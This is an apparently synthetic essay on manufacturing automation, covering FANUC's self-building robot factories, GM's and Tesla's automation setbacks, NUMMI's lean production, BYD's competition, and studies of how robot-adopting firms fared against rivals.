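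Robots were already assembling FANUC's motors in 1983, as Hartley (1983) reported in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*. Larger products have been harder to automate. When FANUC announced its 750,000th robot in 2021, its American subsidiary described the factories as "fully automated". But FANUC's description of its robot factory covers only transport, testing and inspection, not assembly. People probably still do some of the assembly, as they do for the machine tools.

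People also look after the machines. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a tour of a hall full of untended machines at FANUC's headquarters. When a lone worker appeared with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, the visitors turned from the machines to stare at him.

FANUC makes an unusually large share of its own components. It lists factories in Japan for controllers, motors, amplifiers, motor sensors, castings, moulds and sheet metal. It still buys semiconductors, other electronics, some mechanical parts, paint and lubricants.

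A new factory also needs a building, which the loop does not make. FANUC's *Consolidated Annual Financial Results* (2026) lists its buildings at ¥325 billion and its machinery and equipment at ¥49 billion as of March 2025. Machinery was 13% of the combined value, and FANUC had not made all of it. This figure understates machinery's share of a new factory's value, because companies write off machines faster than buildings and some of the buildings are offices. Even so, the loop probably produces less than half of a new FANUC factory by value.

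Robots are a small part of what a robot factory needs. In 2014 FANUC had more than 2,700 robots at work in the 20 factories at its headquarters. By 2021 it was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. At that rate, it could have made another 2,700 in about ten days, which would have been enough to double its capacity if a robot factory needed nothing but robots.

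### Similar machines, different results

Buying automated machines did not guarantee that a firm would use them well. In 1984 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied *flexible manufacturing systems*, groups of computer-controlled machine tools with automatic transport between them that can switch from one part to another. His article *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986) compared 35 systems in the United States with 60 in Japan:

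| Average per system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 7 | 6 |
| Kinds of part made | 10 | 93 |
| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Parts made per day | 88 | 120 |
| Hours of metal cutting per day | 8.3 | 20.2 |

Eighteen of the Japanese systems could run unattended, but none of the American ones could. Jaikumar blamed management. American firms used flexible machines like an ordinary production line, to make large numbers of a few parts. In Japan, the engineers who designed a system stayed with it on the factory floor and kept improving its programs until it was reliable enough to run unattended. Japanese firms also had more engineers and more workers trained on computer-controlled machines, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

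In 1981 the Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki ran a plant with 12 people over two shifts and nobody for the eight hours after midnight. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a newspaper report, quotes its marketing manager as saying that a conventional factory would need 250 workers on every shift. He had a reason to make the comparison look good, because Yamazaki was offering to build unmanned factories for foreign manufacturers at about $20 million each. If Jaikumar was right, a buyer could still have got much less out of such a factory than Yamazaki did.

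### Robot plants at ABB, KUKA and Yaskawa

FANUC's competitors have built similar plants. In 2018 the Swiss engineering group ABB announced a $150 million factory in Shanghai where robots would help make robots. ABB planned to open it by the end of 2020 but opened it in December 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted construction. In April 2017 FANUC announced a factory that it planned to open in August 2018. Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017) reports that the factory would raise FANUC's capacity from 6,000 robots a month to 11,000. If FANUC kept to its schedule, its expansion took 16 months from announcement to opening, compared with about four years for ABB's.

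Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, could build 5,400 robots a month in 2023. Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* (2023) describes a plan to raise that by half with a new ¥20 billion plant, or roughly $4,100 for each extra robot of yearly capacity. The average industrial robot sells for about $31,000, based on the $16.7 billion market in the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) and the roughly 542,000 robots installed in 2024. So the plant would cost about 13% of a year's sales at full capacity. A robot maker with enough orders could easily afford to expand, although its suppliers would need to expand too.

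KUKA cannot have sustained anything close to the rate its director forecast for Guangdong, one robot a minute instead of one every half hour. A plant running around the clock at that rate would make about 526,000 robots a year, almost nine-tenths of all the industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. FANUC's entire capacity of 11,000 robots a month amounts to one every four minutes. The director may have meant the top speed of a single assembly line, or a distant goal.

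### Why output did not explode

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025 and that output was doubling about every eight years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts installations in 2025 slightly higher, at more than 600,000, up 11% from the year before. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies a doubling time of nine to ten years. FANUC's own output doubled about every seven years between 1983 and 2021. In the nineteenth century, American toolmakers grew slightly faster than that.

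The main reason was that too few factories wanted robots. FANUC announced its 500,000th robot in December 2017 and its millionth in September 2023, so it made about 7,200 a month over that period, though for most of it the company could have made 11,000 a month. Hot Air (2017) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article in which FANUC's robots build other robots day and night and stop only when there is no more room to store them. The article presents this as an example of how automated the factories were, but a factory that fills its storage space is making robots faster than customers are buying them.

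FANUC's accounts also suggest that demand was the limit:

| Year to March | Sales (¥ billion) | Operating margin | Spending on plant (¥ billion) | Depreciation (¥ billion) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 623 | 34.6% | 113 | 21 | 6,327 |
| 2018 | 727 | 31.6% | 116 | 34 | 7,163 |
| 2020 | 508 | 17.4% | 70 | 46 | 8,164 |
| 2022 | 733 | 25.0% | 41 | 47 | 8,675 |
| 2025 | 797 | 19.9% | 40 | 46 | 10,113 |

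Over the five years to March 2025, FANUC spent ¥205 billion on plant and wrote off ¥237 billion. Meanwhile it paid 60% of its profits to shareholders, and by March 2026 it held ¥615 billion in cash. FANUC could have paid for much faster growth if it had expected to sell the robots. It cut investment when sales fell during the US-China trade dispute and the pandemic. In July 2026, FANUC told investors that it still had room to make more robots in its existing factories.

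Demand was probably so weak largely because robots were expensive to install. A conventional robot arm needs a fenced-off area, equipment that presents each part in the same position, and a program for each task. A car maker can spread these costs over hundreds of thousands of identical welds, but a small workshop that changes products every week has to pay for much of the work again each time. Cheaper robots would help such a workshop only a little, because the arm is only part of the cost. SemiAnalysis lists high installation and maintenance costs among the reasons automation has often caused more problems than it solved.

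FANUC is trying to reduce these costs with what it calls Physical AI, meaning robots that use AI to adapt to their surroundings. In 2026 it demonstrated a robot that, given general instructions, could handle objects of different shapes without being taught each one. FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference* from April 2026 reported that projects involving several thousand robots were turning into orders, though the company could not tell how many depended on AI. Most uses of Physical AI were still trials in July. If robots become much easier to install, demand could grow much faster than it has since the 1980s.

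Automating assembly did not make robots cheap enough to create that demand, because assembly labour is a small share of the cost. FANUC's accounts give a rough upper limit. If each of its 10,113 employees cost ¥12 million in the year to March 2025, its payroll would have been about 15% of sales. That includes engineers, salespeople and repair staff in more than 100 countries, so the workers who assemble robots must account for much less. Less automated competitors would have more to save by automating. FANUC's automated factories did not remove its need to hire, since its workforce grew by 60% between 2016 and 2025 while its sales grew by only 28%.

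Low closure matters more when demand suddenly rises. FANUC's orders reached a record ¥281.9 billion between April and June 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, as Chiang (2026) reported in *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook as costs and supply bottlenecks weigh*. The company had spare capacity to build robots, but it faced long waits for semiconductors, electronics and mechanical parts. Deliveries in China slowed, and some customers there bought from competitors. FANUC looked for second and third suppliers, because its own robots and machine tools did not help it get chips sooner.

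Parts shortages are a weaker explanation for the slow growth of earlier years, when FANUC had unused capacity and few orders to fill it. Suppliers can also expand. Denain and Rivière think current plans would at least double the output of precision gearboxes by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, much faster than the output of robot arms has been growing.

### FANUC's gains and the rise of Chinese robot makers

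Automation probably helped FANUC earn high profits. Its operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, was 34.6% in the year to March 2016 and 21.4% in the year to March 2026. When ABB agreed to sell its robot business to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, it reported that the business had a 2024 margin of 12.1% on a comparable measure. FANUC's margin also covers controllers and repair services, which may be more profitable than its robots, so the comparison may overstate how profitable the robots are.

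The company itself mostly credits design. Its engineers use standard parts across many products, choose cheaper parts where they can, and shape the products so that machines can assemble them. FANUC makes almost everything in Japan, although customers abroad use 80–90% of its products, and automated factories make this easier despite Japan's high wages and few spare workers. FANUC also tests its products by using them in its own factories, where a robot's designers can find out quickly if it breaks down, much as DJI's engineers could in Shenzhen. FANUC believes this makes its products more reliable, and the high prices customers pay are indirect evidence that they agree.

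Despite these advantages, FANUC did not pull far ahead of its rivals. It made an average of about 87,000 robots a year between 2017 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the number that factories worldwide installed in 2024. Chinese robot makers, most of them far younger, have grown much faster. Their share of installations in China rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. In metalworking and machinery, they had 85% of the Chinese market. China matters most because its factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025.

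The Chinese makers' share fell to 55% that year. Foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27% and domestic suppliers' by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China's car industry installed 38% more robots, and FANUC reported much higher robot sales in China, partly because of electric cars. One year is too short to show that the Chinese makers have stopped gaining share, but they have not yet pushed foreign firms out of the more demanding work.

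Chinese competition also only partly explains FANUC's lower margins. Its margin had already fallen to 17.4% in the year to March 2020, when Chinese makers still had less than a third of their home market. Sales had dropped 30% in two years while FANUC was paying for large new factories. Since then its profits have partly recovered. In April 2026 it forecast net profit of ¥92.1 billion for the following six months but earned ¥112.6 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Fanuc Corporation Announces Increase In H1 Bottom Line* (2026).

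FANUC also believes it has kept its market share in controllers for Chinese machine tools, but its comparison excludes the cheapest Chinese controllers. Some of its Chinese orders in 2026 came from the boom in machining parts for humanoid robots. Like Brown and Sharpe, which sold milling machines to other toolmakers, FANUC is helping equip firms that may later compete with it.

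## Car makers that bet on automation: General Motors and Tesla

Car makers have long been among the biggest buyers of robots from FANUC and its competitors. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla from 2016 went further than most and expected the factory itself to give them an advantage over rivals. Neither had a production loop, because cars are not used to build car factories. But both tested an earlier step in the competitive argument, that a firm with more automated plants will make better and cheaper products than its rivals.

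GM even owned half of a robot maker. In 1982 it founded GMFanuc Robotics with FANUC, which bought GM's half ten years later.

### What General Motors bought

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, according to a University of Texas project on GM's automation. American executives blamed wages. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, decided to replace expensive workers with robots.

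The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of this at $40–45 billion, while Lean Blog (2016) puts it at $90 billion over ten years. GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on its car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989. The finance chief added that the $34.7 billion would have bought both Toyota and Nissan. The past and planned spending come to about $80 billion, so the higher estimate is plausible if it covers all capital spending over a decade. Robots were only part of that spending, as Assembly Magazine also describes new plants in at least six American states.

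GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. The analyst Maryann Keller saw painting robots there spray each other instead of the cars. According to the summary of her account in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991), the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. The University of Texas' *Results* adds that robots smashed cars and that the monitoring computers produced more data than anyone had time to read.

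A plant full of new machines can perform badly because each unreliable machine makes the others less useful. Suppose a line stops whenever any one of its robots stops, and each robot works 99% of the time. A line with 50 robots runs 61% of the time, and one with 260 runs only 7% of the time. If engineers first get each robot to 99.9%, the line with 260 runs 77% of the time. Real plants do better than this, because some robots work side by side and half-finished cars wait between sections.

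Hamtramck later improved. The magazine article that repeated Keller's account profiled the factory as one of the best plants of 1991, six years after it opened.

GM's costs did not fall as Smith had hoped. Tuck's case study reports that some plants ran at half their capacity, and that by 1986 GM had the highest production costs in the industry. Robert Lutz, an executive who worked at all three big American car makers, explained that the company had replaced hourly workers with technicians who cost more. The machines were also so expensive that they paid for themselves only if they ran at full capacity.

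The case study's most dramatic comparison is between the 11.7 cars per employee that GM made in 1986 and Toyota's 57.7. It is misleading because GM's factories also made more than two-thirds of its parts, while Toyota bought far more from suppliers. Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan, two economists the case study cites, offer better evidence. They found that GM's productivity fell between 1984 and 1991. GM's share of the American market dropped from 48% to 36% under Smith, but automation cannot explain all of that decline, since GM was also reorganising its divisions, facing strikes and competing with cars that many buyers preferred.

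### The lightly automated plant at Fremont

NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota, offers a useful comparison with GM's own strategy. In 1982 GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, which had a long record of strikes and absenteeism. The two companies reopened it as NUMMI in December 1984, using Toyota's management methods. About 85% of its first 2,200 hourly workers had worked at the old plant. A GM manager there described it as 10–20% less automated than a typical GM small-car factory, although its body shop had 170 robots.

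John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared NUMMI with three other plants. *The International Assembly Plant study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) explains how his method grew into a worldwide survey. The method counts only tasks that nearly every assembly plant does, and it adjusts for differences such as car size. In this first comparison, Krafcik also adjusted for how much of its welding each plant had automated.

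| Plant | Hours of work per car | Adjusted hours |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham (Massachusetts) | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| GM, Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| GM–Toyota, Fremont, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota, Takaoka (Japan) | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Unadjusted hours at Fremont fell by half, partly because the new car was simpler to build. Adjusted hours still fell by a third. In 1989 buyers reported 117 problems per 100 cars from NUMMI, against an average of 151 for all cars sold in the United States. The figure rose to 145 the next year, when the plant changed models, and then returned to 117.

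NUMMI had some advantages besides its management. Its workers had lost their jobs once before, it tested applicants for three days, and Toyota had already worked out how to build the car in Japan. The chairman of the union's bargaining committee accepted that the closure had made workers more receptive, but pointed out that other plants had laid people off without any such improvement. NUMMI also increased production slowly, taking sixteen months from its first car to reach full production on two shifts.

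NUMMI was efficient, but its first car, the Chevrolet Nova, sold poorly, and in 1988 the plant ran at less than 60% of capacity.

MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, extended the comparison to 62 plants around the world. They distinguished traditional mass production from *lean production*, Toyota's approach. A lean plant keeps few spare parts, so that problems show up at once, and trains its workers to solve them. The table shows averages for each group, and its defect figures include only defects that an assembly plant can control.

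| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours, 104 defects per 100 cars | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

The more automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production. Robots therefore seem to have saved labour even in badly organised plants, which makes GM's decision look less foolish than the stories about Hamtramck suggest. Some of that saving follows by definition, since a step done by a machine takes no assembly worker's time. Among the best plants, organisation mattered more than automation. The six best had automated 36% of their production steps, hardly more than the 32% at productive plants with poor quality.

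MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a high level of automation helps only when combined with lean production. Their data cover a single period, so they cannot show whether lean production or automation should come first, and very few of the plants were lean without being highly automated. But their visits led them to believe that the best firms had organised their production before adding more machines. Jaikumar had reached a similar conclusion about American and Japanese machining systems.

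### Musk's tenfold claim

Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010, after the joint venture ended. At the company's 2016 shareholder meeting, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that engineers could gain at least ten times as much by improving "the machine that makes the machine", meaning the factory, as by improving the car. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Machines Monologue* has the full speech. He calculated a factory's output as

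output = volume × density × velocity,

where density is the share of the building's space that cars take up and velocity is how fast they move through it. Musk estimated that cars filled only 2–3% of the space in Tesla's factory and thought 20–30% might be possible. The best car factories finished a car every 25 seconds. With five metres of line per car, that is 0.2 metres a second, and he thought at least a walking pace of one metre a second was reasonable. Together, the two changes would raise output fiftyfold, so his promise of a tenfold gain was cautious by his own arithmetic.

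The formula leaves out the labour each car needs. If a car takes 20 hours of labour, roughly NUMMI's figure, then finishing one every 25 seconds requires 2,880 people working at the same time. Finishing one every five seconds requires 14,400 people, or machines that can do the same work. A factory can reach Musk's speed only if it simplifies the car, uses faster machines or fits far more workers and robots along the line.

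Musk also wanted Tesla to design its own factory equipment instead of buying it from a catalogue. Electrek's *Elon Musk goes on a ‘machines building machines’ rant* (2016) reports that he had already spoken of packaging Tesla's battery plant as a product that the company could reproduce. Soon after the 2016 meeting, Tesla agreed to buy Grohmann Engineering, a German firm that built automated production lines, and then wound down Grohmann's work for other car makers. This is one of the few cases where a firm kept machines it valued from its rivals. Tesla still bought most of its robots from KUKA and FANUC, which also sold to its rivals.

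### The Model 3 ramp

The first big test was the Model 3, a cheaper car that Tesla began building in July 2017. Musk forecast 20,000 cars in December alone, and Tesla told investors that it would make 5,000 a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. Its production reports tell a different story:

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Final seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
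| July–September 2017 | 260 | 20 | |
| October–December 2017 | 2,425 | 190 | 793 |
| January–March 2018 | 9,766 | 750 | 2,020 |
| April–June 2018 | 28,578 | 2,200 | 5,031 |
| July–September 2018 | 53,239 | 4,100 | |
| April–June 2019 | 72,531 | 5,600 | |

Tesla postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week first to March 2018 and then to June. It reached that rate in the last week of June, after a special effort, but did not average it over a whole quarter until the spring of 2019, well over a year after its original deadline.

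The earliest bottleneck was in Nevada, where an automated line joined battery cells into modules. Musk said in November 2017 that a contractor had failed to deliver two of the line's four sections, so Tesla had to redesign them and rewrite the software. Meanwhile, workers assembled modules by hand. In 2018 Tesla brought over another line, which Grohmann had built in Germany.

At Fremont, Tesla installed a complicated network of conveyors to carry parts to the assembly line, but it did not work and Tesla removed it. Tesla also used a robot to lay fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but robots are bad at picking up fluffy materials. After trying to fix the robot, Tesla tested whether the mats made the car quieter. They made no difference, so Tesla got rid of both the mats and the robot.

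In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his. That June the company took only weeks to set up another assembly line, with much more manual work, in a huge tent in the car park. Musk later told an interviewer that engineers should first question whether a requirement is necessary, then remove parts, simplify what remains, speed it up and automate last. He said he had done these steps in reverse with the Model 3.

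According to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk*, Peter Mertens, a former head of development at Audi, recalled that Volkswagen's executives recognised Tesla's trouble from their own launches and expected the company to get through it. Some delay was probably normal for a new car. But output rose while Tesla was removing some of its machines, which is fairly good evidence, though not conclusive, that those machines had been slowing production. Tesla was also adding staff and a new line at the time, which could explain some of the increase.

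### Castings and Shanghai

Musk still expected manufacturing to be Tesla's long-term competitive advantage, as he told CleanTechnica in 2020. By then the company was gaining more from simplifying the car than from adding robots.

The Model 3's rear underbody was made of about 70 pieces of metal. For the Model Y, which went into production in 2020, Tesla replaced most of them with two large aluminium castings and later with one. A giant press makes the whole section by injecting molten metal into a mould, so there are far fewer joints to weld and the body shop needs fewer robots. Like Ford's dies at Willow Run, the moulds are expensive to change.

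Tesla then built its Shanghai factory quickly, now that it knew what to put inside. Reports give the time from groundbreaking to trial production as either 168 days or about eight months. The two figures agree because the 168 days were working days, which at five a week span 235 calendar days, or just under eight months. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered its first Shanghai-built cars at the end of December, so the construction lag was almost a year.

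Tesla estimated that each unit of capacity at its Shanghai plant cost about 65% less than on its American Model 3 line. The company was installing a second version of a process it had already corrected in California, and the city provided land and permits quickly. In 2022 the plant made more than half of Tesla's cars.

For several years Musk's prediction looked right. Tesla's deliveries rose from 245,000 in 2018 to 1.81 million in 2023, doubling about every 21 months. Tesla told shareholders in 2022 that its average cost of making a car had fallen from $84,000 in 2017 to $36,000. Much of that fall came from selling smaller cars, but Tesla also credited the design of its cars and factories. Its operating margin in 2022 was nearly 17%, very high for a car maker.

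### Tesla and BYD in 2026

Tesla's deliveries fell in 2024 and again in 2025, to about 1.64 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it delivered 486,532 cars, 2% fewer than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 2.6%, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). The margin had been 1.4% in the previous quarter, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (2026).

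BYD, a Chinese battery maker that moved into cars, sold about 1.32 million cars in the same quarter, up 19%. That made it the world's fourth-largest car maker, according to ChinaTechNews' *BYD November Sales Top 500,000 Vehicles to Hit Yearly High* (2026). If the world buys about 90 million cars a year, BYD had roughly 6% of the market and Tesla 2%. BYD's total includes plug-in hybrids, which Tesla doesn't make. But in November BYD sold about 322,500 fully electric cars, twice Tesla's monthly average for the third quarter.

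BYD makes more of each car itself than most of its competitors do. When the Swiss bank UBS took apart a BYD Seal in 2023, it estimated that BYD had made about 75% of the components and that the car cost about 15% less to build than a Tesla Model 3 built in Shanghai. The 75% is a share of the car, not of a new factory, so it doesn't measure closure. The consultancy AlixPartners found in 2024 that Chinese electric car makers also develop new models faster, taking about 20 months compared with about 40 at older firms.

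It is tempting to conclude that BYD simply beat Tesla at manufacturing, but the evidence points to several causes.

Tesla's factories do not seem to have become worse. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 18% to 19.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Operating profit fell because Tesla spent more on AI, research and stock awards and earned less from selling emissions credits to other car makers.

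Over a longer period, lower prices did more damage. Barchart, an investor site, reports that the gross margin on Tesla's cars fell from 25.4% to 17.5% in five years, and blames price cuts. If costs had stayed the same, a price cut of about 10% would have caused that drop.

Tesla also had more factory capacity than it could use. In 2025 its plants could make more than 2.3 million cars a year, but it sold about 1.64 million. The age of its models probably contributed to the shortfall. According to Tesla (2026), 98% of the cars it delivered in the third quarter were Model 3s and Model Ys, which first went on sale in 2017 and 2020. Tesla has updated both since, but buyers, especially in China, have had many newer cars to choose from.

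Politics contributed to Tesla's decline but cannot have started it. Fortune (2025) describes a consumer backlash in early 2025, when Musk was working closely with President Trump. *Musk reminds the world Tesla is a tech company* (Confino, 2024) reports that deliveries had already fallen by 8.5% in the first quarter of 2024. Musk responded that spring by telling investors they should value Tesla for self-driving software rather than as a car maker.

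Government policy also moved sales between quarters. Americans rushed to buy electric cars before a tax credit ended in September 2025. Tesla delivered about 50,000 more cars than it built that quarter, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. Sales in late 2025 are therefore a poor baseline for judging 2026.

BYD's record shows that efficient factories give a company little protection from competitors. It sold 4.12 million vehicles from January to November 2026, 1.4% fewer than a year earlier. Sales abroad rose 83% to 1.68 million, so sales in China fell by about a quarter. In a Chinese news report, *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑* (2026), 周 points to the many competing plug-in hybrids. BYD made parts in-house and developed cars quickly throughout this period, but it lost customers at home because so many Chinese rivals could do similar things.

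BYD's growth abroad depends partly on trade policy. The European Union has put temporary quotas on imported hybrids, and BYD is buying a French factory from the British company Ineos, according to 中财网's *比亚迪11月销量破50万 海外本地化提速对冲贸易壁垒* (2026). In 2024 the United States set a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, which spared Tesla from competing with BYD there.

Neither company kept much of what it saved through cheaper production, because most of the gains have gone to car buyers. Tesla earned about $1,600 for each car it delivered in the third quarter of 2026, even counting profits from its energy business. Analysts cited in the same Chinese financial report expect BYD to earn 36.3 billion yuan in 2026, or a little over $1,100 per car.

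### Automating early and being copied

GM and Tesla both installed machines before deciding what the machines needed to do. Because conventional robots need a fixed task, each later change to the car or the process meant more reprogramming and new equipment. The University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* argues that GM gave its managers and workers too little time to master the technology. Ford and Chrysler automated more slowly, mainly because they were close to bankruptcy and could not afford to go faster.

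Tesla recovered faster than GM. It began removing bad automation within a year, while GM's board kept approving more spending even after internal studies in 1985 found that Japan's cost advantage had not changed.

Once a method works, rivals can copy the equipment quickly. Idra, the Italian company that built Tesla's casting presses, belongs to LK Technology of Hong Kong, which also sells presses to Chinese car makers. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, launched a car with a one-piece rear casting in late 2022, about two years after Tesla. Xiaomi, a phone maker that had never sold a car, followed in 2024 with a casting that replaced 72 parts.

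Competitors took longer to learn Toyota's way of running a factory. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) reports that a GM team correctly explained why NUMMI worked in a confidential 35-page report in January 1987, but the company struggled to act on it. By 1993 American car makers needed an average of 20 hours to assemble a car, against 18.2 at Japanese-owned plants in North America. *The Beginning of an Auto Renaissance?* (Cort, 2007) reported that, counting engines and body panels as well, the gap between the most and least productive car makers in the United States was still 7.33 hours in 2005 and 5.17 in 2006. By then the difference was worth only about $300 a car, but for more than twenty years GM had been part-owner of a factory that used Toyota's methods.

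## Whether faster producers stay ahead: robot buyers in Europe and solar makers in China

People remember the General Motors and Tesla cases partly because so much went wrong, so data on thousands of ordinary manufacturers give a better idea of what usually happens when a firm automates before its competitors. These firms bought robots to make goods such as food, plastics and metal parts, so they had no production loop. But the data can still show whether a firm that automates takes business from its rivals, and whether its lead keeps growing.

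### What happened to firms that bought robots

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers, covering some 5,500 firms in all between 1990 and 2016. Every four years, the firms reported whether they used robots. In a sample of almost 100 firms surveyed throughout, those that had begun using robots by 1998 grew their workforce by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while those that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20%.

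That gap overstates the effect of the robots because better firms are more likely to buy them, which economists call *selection*. The Spanish robot buyers were already larger and more productive before they bought any. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found the same pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers. Only 598 of them bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those 598 employed a fifth of all the workers. Robots were bought by 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer (*Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*). If a growing firm buys robots to keep up with its orders, the robots will seem to have caused the growth.

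Koch and his co-authors dealt with selection in two ways. They compared each firm with its own past, adjusting for industry-wide changes each year. They also estimated each firm's chance of buying robots from its earlier sales, productivity, exports and other characteristics, and gave more weight to firms whose choice was unlikely given that estimate. A firm with an 80% chance of buying robots that bought none counts as five firms (1 divided by 0.2), while a non-buyer with a 10% chance counts as about 1.1. This weighting makes the firms without robots resemble those with them.

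The French study used a simpler method. It compared the five-year growth of firms in the same industry and area, allowing for their initial size and productivity. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that firms with better prospects may still have been more likely to buy robots.

| | Spain, 1990–2016 | France, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Production of robot buyers | Output up almost 25% within four years | Value added up 20% |
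| Employment at robot buyers | Up 10% | Hours worked up 11% |
| Labour's share at robot buyers | Down 5–7 percentage points (of output) | Down 4 percentage points (of value added) |
| Employment at competitors | Down 10% if robot users go from none to half of industry sales | Down 2.5% for each 10-point rise in competitors' robot adoption |

These estimates may be somewhat too high. The Spanish survey asked about robots only every four years, so the 25% gain could have taken up to seven years to appear. Koch and colleagues also checked whether firms were growing unusually fast before they bought robots. In the weighted comparison, future buyers already had about 7% more output than expected. Given the margin of error, this could be chance, but it could also mean that part of the gain would have come without robots. In France, when larger firms count for more, the rise in value added shrinks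 to 9% and the productivity gain disappears.

Robot buyers took business from other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that robot adoption in France created enough jobs at the buyers to raise an average industry's employment by 0.7%, while their competitors lost 3.9%. The French buyers that exported also lowered their prices, which helps explain how they won customers. The Spanish evidence on competitors is weaker, because the estimated job losses at other firms were too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero when Koch and his co-authors measured automation by the number of robots in an industry rather than by robot users' share of sales.

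### A higher level or a faster rate

A firm that gains 25% in four years could have made a single improvement or started to grow permanently faster. The table shows its output relative to a rival's in each case, assuming the two firms started equal.

| Years since buying robots | Single gain of 25% | Gain of 25% every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 3.05 |
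| 40 | 1.25 | 9.31 |

The two columns are identical after four years, so a study that follows firms for only five years cannot distinguish them. If the gain comes once, a rival that buys the same robots four years later catches up completely. If it repeats, the leader stays 25% ahead of that rival forever, and a rival that never buys robots falls further behind each year.

Saving labour usually gives a firm a one-time gain. A robot that replaces a welder removes the welder's wages from the cost of each product, but it cannot remove them again the next year. To save more, the firm has to automate another task, and its wage bill cannot fall below zero.

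Using Spanish data, Koch and his co-authors estimated that robots added between 0.4% and 1% to a firm's productivity each year, and that almost all of this carried over to the next year. Ten years of robot use would therefore add about 4–10%. Their equation assumes that the tenth year with robots helps as much as the first, so this total is not evidence that the gains continue. Even at 1% a year, a robot user would need about 70 years to become twice as productive as an otherwise identical rival. Only firms that exported gained at all, probably because they had enough customers to make full use of the machines.

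The productivity gap between Spanish firms with and without robots did not widen steadily either. Robot users did better until 2007, but firms without robots did markedly better between 2007 and 2014. The financial crisis may have affected the two groups differently, so this reversal does not prove that the benefits of robots had run out, but it is hard to reconcile with a compounding advantage.

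Automation can also leave a firm behind its competitors before it helps. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied tens of thousands of American manufacturers using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. AI here meant software that makes predictions or decisions, such as a camera system that spots faulty products. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

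At first, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive. The true loss could be larger, because better firms tend to adopt new technology. McElheran and her co-authors tried to correct for this by using whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back, and the estimated loss grew to 44%. They apply that figure only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having those skills, and it is much too large for a typical factory.

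Some of the early loss came from disruption on the factory floor. AI users held more half-finished goods, invested in industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest losses, about half of which came from dropping management practices that had worked well. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. The later gains cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI.

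A dip like this lengthens each round of automation, because a new plant that works badly for a year or two adds little capacity. It also favours newcomers, because they have fewer working routines to disrupt than an established firm, even if that firm has more machines and experience.

### How much rivals learn from the leader

A single gain in output could still lead to a lasting advantage through the learning curve, since a firm that sells more also gains experience faster. This depends on whether rivals learn from that experience too. Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested this in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using quarterly shipments of computer memory chips from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chip, each with more memory than the last.

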